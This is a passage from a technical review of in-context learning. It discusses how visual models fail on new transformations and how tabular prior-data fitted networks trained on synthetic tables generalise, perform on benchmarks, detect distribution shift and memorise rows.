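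On this view, success on a new coding would be little evidence about unseen families, but failure is informative because a model that cannot learn a new coding is unlikely to learn a new kind of measurement g from the prompt. Large language models can attach an arbitrary word to a class they know, whereas LVM could not reliably attach a new colour to an edge.

Changing which edges count is a larger shift, because it alters g. Khatri and colleagues' examples outlined only the main objects, but TinyVICL, which had been trained on more detailed drawings, kept marking the fine detail. If the two kinds of drawing differ only in how strong an edge must be to be included, one could still call that threshold a new parameter.

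Comparing two scores can separate an error in c from an error in g. For segmentation, a strict score would require the colours used in the example, while a lenient score would first match the model's colours to the correct regions in whatever way fits best. A low strict score and a high lenient score would mean the model had found the regions but kept its old colours. Halady and colleagues use the strict score because they want to measure adaptation, and note that some models would do better on the lenient one.

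They also treat every example pair as defining its own task. In one of their tests, the example pair is a grey picture of a wolf in a snowy forest and a coloured version of it, and the query is a grey picture of a bison in a forest. The task could be to add plausible colours or to use the colours of the snowy scene. LVM's output was closer to the original photograph, while SD-VICL's arguably fitted the example better. A single pair doesn't show which rule the user meant, so a low score may reflect a different reading of the task. Several pairs from different scenes would make it more likely that the task is to add plausible colours.

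Rotating a picture by 90 degrees or flipping it left to right is a clearer case of a new form, at least for a model trained only on tasks that leave everything in place. The output at each point then depends on a different point of the photograph, so no choice of colours c can produce it. None of the six models learned to rotate pictures from an example, and most did no better on flips than copying the example's output would. Matching parts by appearance doesn't help either, because it determines what each part should look like but not where it should go.

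MAE-VQGAN beat the copy baseline on flips for all but one dataset. It could have learned flipping as a new transformation from a single pair, but its training figures came from computer-vision papers, which may well include pictures next to their mirror images. Halady and colleagues acknowledge that these models' training tasks overlap with the tests in VIBE. Settling this would require training the same model on figures without mirror images and testing it on flips again.

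## Tabular models trained on synthetic functions

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) is a transformer that trains on millions of computer-generated tables and then makes predictions on real ones without changing its weights. In a table of loan applicants, for example, each row might give an applicant's age, income and debt, with a label for whether they repaid. The labelled rows are the prompt examples, and a row without a label is the query.

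PFNs use Garg and colleagues' numerical set-up on a much larger scale, with a far more varied training mixture. Their developers know what is in that mixture, but nobody knows which function produced a real table. The problem is reversed with language models, because an experimenter can choose the test function but can't tell what the training text contained.

### Why the objective leads to Bayesian prediction

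Training splits each synthetic table into prompt rows D and query rows. The model gives a probability q to each possible label, and training minimises the average of

−log q(y | x, D)

over all the synthetic tables, as Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) write in *TabICLv2*. Here x is a query and y its true label, so the penalty is small when the model gave the true label a high probability.

Suppose the answer is "yes" in 70% of the synthetic tables that could have produced a particular prompt and query, weighted by how often the generator produces them. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average penalty is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9, with a minimum of 0.61 at q = 0.7. Bayes' rule also gives 0.7, with the generator as the prior. Training on enough samples from the generator therefore pushes the model towards the Bayesian answer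 without the developers having to calculate it.

This argument covers only tables the generator can produce. For other tables, *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* proves that, under certain conditions, the ideal Bayesian predictor converges to the closest match in its prior. The predictor could therefore do well on a real table outside its prior if the prior contains something similar.

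### How developers design the tables

TabPFN, which brought this approach to tables, generates its training data with structural causal models. The generator draws a random graph without loops and computes each node as a noisy random function of the nodes that point to it. It then picks some nodes as columns and one as the target. For example, a hidden node u could determine two columns, a = 2u + noise and b = max(0, u) + noise, and a label that is "yes" when u is above 1. The table includes a, b and the label but not u, so the model has to predict the label from two other effects of u.

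The rule that best predicts the label from a and b is not one of the functions in the graph. Developers therefore cannot list the function families in the training mixture, even though they can draw as many tables from it as they like.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *TabClustPFN* that TabPFN was trained on about 130 million synthetic tables. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Google's TabFM used hundreds of millions. TabICL added graphs whose functions are ensembles of decision trees. The generator for Seldon, a recent successor, draws node functions from linear, smooth and piecewise-constant families, according to Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026). It also removes cells from half of the tables to imitate missing data, and discards tables whose target can't be predicted from the other columns.

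### Results on real tables

These models now lead TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 real datasets, ahead of tuned ensembles of decision trees. On 16 November 2026, Seldon ranked fourth of 109 entries, although it was trained only on synthetic tables and not tuned to the datasets. Its Elo rating, a score based on pairwise wins, was 1904, compared with 1000 for a random forest with default settings.

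Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, ran a harder comparison on 142 datasets. They tuned and ensembled the conventional methods but used three tabular models as released, one of which had trained on real tables. At least one of the three beat every conventional method on 50% of the datasets and matched the best of them on another 20%. The conventional methods won on the remaining 42 datasets. The tabular models tended to do poorly on datasets with more than 100,000 training rows and on datasets where the queries came from groups absent from the prompt, such as a new hospital.

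Several of the benchmark's creators also develop tabular models, but the datasets and code are public. Contamination is less of a concern than with language models, because a generator is very unlikely to reproduce a real table. Developers may still have adjusted their generators after seeing benchmark scores.

### Does the synthetic distribution contain close matches?

A model can do well on real tables without generalising to unseen families if those tables closely resemble the synthetic ones it was trained on. Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, measured this resemblance for four models. They summarised each table with 21 statistics, such as the share of missing cells, the skew of the columns and the strength of the link between columns and target. They then drew 1,024 synthetic tables from each generator and counted a real table as covered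 if it was closer to at least one synthetic table than that table's fifth-nearest synthetic neighbour was.

TabICLv2's generator covered 58% of TabArena's classification datasets, and a reconstruction of another model's generator covered none. These percentages depend on the cut-off. TabICLv2's coverage was 37% with the nearest neighbour as the cut-off and 84% with the twentieth.

TabICLv2 had both the best coverage and the best predictions, but its architecture or training could explain the better predictions. In pairwise comparisons of the other three models, the model with closer synthetic tables did better on only 29–65% of the datasets, depending on the pair and the benchmark.

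The statistics also do little to distinguish function families. The measure of association sorts values into ten bins and ignores the order of the bins, so a rising straight line would get the same scores as a function made by cutting that line into ten equal pieces and shuffling their heights. A "covered" dataset could therefore still come from an unseen family.

#### Changing the synthetic distribution

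In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture and training budget fixed and changed only the synthetic training tables. The table shows average AUC (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) on real datasets.

| Synthetic tables in training | TabArena (21 datasets) | OpenML-CC18 (31 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN's original generator | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| TabICLv2's generator | 0.79 | 0.72 |
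| Five kinds of mechanism, one per table | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Several kinds combined within a table | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Both of the above | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| One kind per table, plus skewed columns, missing cells and noisy labels | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Dropping the combined tables from the mixture lowered the AUC from 0.83 to 0.79 on one benchmark and to 0.74 on the other. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that after training on some combinations, models learn new ones more easily. But the combined tables also used a different method to choose columns and targets, which may explain part of the drop.

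Each model trained on only 40,000 tables. The model trained on tables from TabPFN's generator scored close to guessing on OpenML-CC18, yet TabPFN itself predicts well after training on about 3,000 times as many. The experiment may therefore show which tables improve a model fastest, rather than which would produce the best model after longer training. It shows that the design of the synthetic distribution strongly affects performance. However, it doesn't exclude one kind of mechanism, such as trees, from training and then test the model on tables of that kind, so it doesn't show whether a model can generalise beyond that distribution.

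#### Training on a single real table

The strongest evidence that training tasks need not closely match test tasks comes from Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*. They trained each model on one real table. For each task, they chose a random column as the target and a random subset of the others as inputs, so a table with ten columns provides about 5,000 tasks. A model trained only on the pixels of handwritten digits could predict Californian house prices, and one trained on a table about colleges performed nearly as well as a random forest on two benchmark collections.

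The models' performance depended on the number of tasks. They did barely better than guessing with five tasks, but did well with tens of thousands. Training on a table from the same field as the test data gave no advantage.

Shaheen and colleagues conclude that the models learn to find relevant rows and combine their labels. In one test, they added an exact copy of each query, with its label, to the prompt. Across 88 models, those that made better use of the copies also did better on ordinary prompts, with a correlation of 0.89. In a second test, a model trained on 1,732 real tables did just as well when they forced its attention to use a symmetric similarity measure, as nearest-neighbour methods do.

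Both results are also consistent with methods other than lookup. Any good learner would use an exact copy, and a gradient step towards least squares also relies on a symmetric similarity, xᵢ · x. Shaheen and colleagues also argue that the house-price result contradicts the Bayesian account, because the training and test tables have nothing in common. But tables about different subjects can contain functions of the same form. For example, a pixel's brightness may rise smoothly with its neighbour's, much as house prices rise with income. Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to models trained on synthetic tables.

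### Functions that some models cannot learn

Neuralk-AI also tested ten tabular models on artificial tables with a known best possible accuracy. In one table, the label indicated whether an odd number of eight binary columns were 1, with 5% of labels flipped. Seldon, its smaller version and one other model reached the best possible accuracy of 95.4%, and TabFM reached 93.8%. The other six scored between 51% and 67%.

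Eight binary columns allow only 256 different rows. The tables had 2,000 rows, 1,600 of them in the prompt, so unless there were extra columns, each possible row appeared in the prompt about six times. A majority vote among identical rows would have come within a percentage point of the best accuracy. Averaging over similar rows fails because changing the value in any one column reverses the correct label. Most of these models therefore could neither work out the rule nor match identical rows precisely enough to do without it.

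Seldon has nearly the same architecture as Kumo-Tabular, which scored 67%, so the difference in scores probably comes from training. However, the function may not be new to Seldon, since a piecewise-constant function can represent it.

In another test, the label was the sign of sin(50x), again with 5% of labels flipped. Seldon scored 91.7%, close to the best possible 94.5%, while TabICLv2 scored 50.0%, no better than guessing. Neighbouring rows would have been enough to predict the label here too, because about 25 prompt rows fall between one change of sign and the next if x ranges over four units.

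Neuralk-AI designed both Seldon and the tests, so Seldon's lead is weaker evidence than the failures of strong competitors. TabICLv2 does well on real tables but fails on a function that a simple vote among nearby points could learn. This suggests that its success on real tables depends on how well its training suits them, rather than on a procedure that works for any function.

#### Why more rows may not help

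*Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* gives a theoretical reason to expect such limits. It splits a model's error into variance, which is how much the prediction changes from one random prompt to another, and bias, which is how far the average prediction is from the truth. For a one-layer transformer, the variance goes to zero as the prompt grows, whatever the weights, but the bias can remain.

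This is because attention can give similar rows only a limited number of times more weight than distant ones. If 1% of the rows are close to the query and each gets 20 times the weight of a distant row, together they receive about 17% of the attention, whether the prompt has a thousand rows or a million. Distant rows keep their influence as the prompt grows, so the architecture alone doesn't guarantee that predictions converge to the truth on every kind of task.

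TabPFN behaved the same way on a simulated problem in which the probability of "yes" was ½ + ½ sin(x₁ + … + x₅). Its variance kept falling as the prompt grew, but its bias stopped falling at about 1,000 rows, roughly the length of the longest prompts it was trained on. When the prompt contained only the rows nearest to each query, the bias kept falling. Pickens, Gohel and Satya (2026), in *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation*, likewise note that TabPFN's behaviour on a new kind of task depends on how well the task matches its synthetic training data.

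### When the queries differ from the prompt

In most synthetic training, the prompt and query rows come from the same process. A model may therefore fail without warning if, for example, the prompt rows describe patients from one hospital and the query rows describe patients from another. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such harmful shifts that doesn't need labels for the query rows.

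The test sets aside some labelled rows from the original source and briefly retrains the last part of the network to predict these rows correctly while contradicting its earlier predictions on the new rows. If the new rows resemble the old ones, these two aims conflict and the error on the labelled rows stays high. The error falls further when the new rows are very different, because the network can then do both. The test raises an alarm when the error is lower than in nearly all trial runs on rows from the original source. With a 5% threshold and 99 trial runs, the chance of a false alarm is at most 6%.

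On 14 datasets, the test detected harmful shifts at least as well as 15 other methods. But the proof that it detects shifts applies only to extreme ones, and requires a condition that failed on all ten datasets Nguyen and colleagues checked. They also used data they knew was shifted to choose the learning rate for their main results, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover those results.

Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of TabPFN trained on synthetic tables with built-in shifts, generated by causal models that change over time. Every harmful shift remained harmful, and this version did worse on three datasets. Training on one kind of shift evidently did not prepare it for the others.

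The test can't reveal an unseen function family if the whole table comes from it. The prompt and the queries would then have the same source, so there would be no difference for the test to detect, however poor the predictions.

### Remembering rows and remembering families

Tabular models can also memorise individual rows, which matters for privacy when developers fine-tune them on real data. To detect this, Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, designed prompts that contain no information about the answer. If the possible labels are "yes" and "no", the prompt contains two copies of the query row, one with each label. The prompt gives no basis for choosing between the labels, but a model that has memorised the row may favour the correct one.

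Researchers fine-tuned ConTextTab, a model trained on real tables, for up to 500 passes over the same prompts and queries. In eight of ten tasks, at least some training settings left detectable traces of memorisation. In the clearest cases, a row from the fine-tuning data scored higher on the test than a new row up to 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the model trained on several datasets with random prompts, only one task showed such traces, and only after more passes than developers normally use.

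Memorising a row helps a model only if that row comes up again. Synthetic training keeps generating new tables, so it encourages models to learn function families, which also help with unseen rows. A model could therefore show no trace of memorised rows and still depend entirely on the function families it was trained on.
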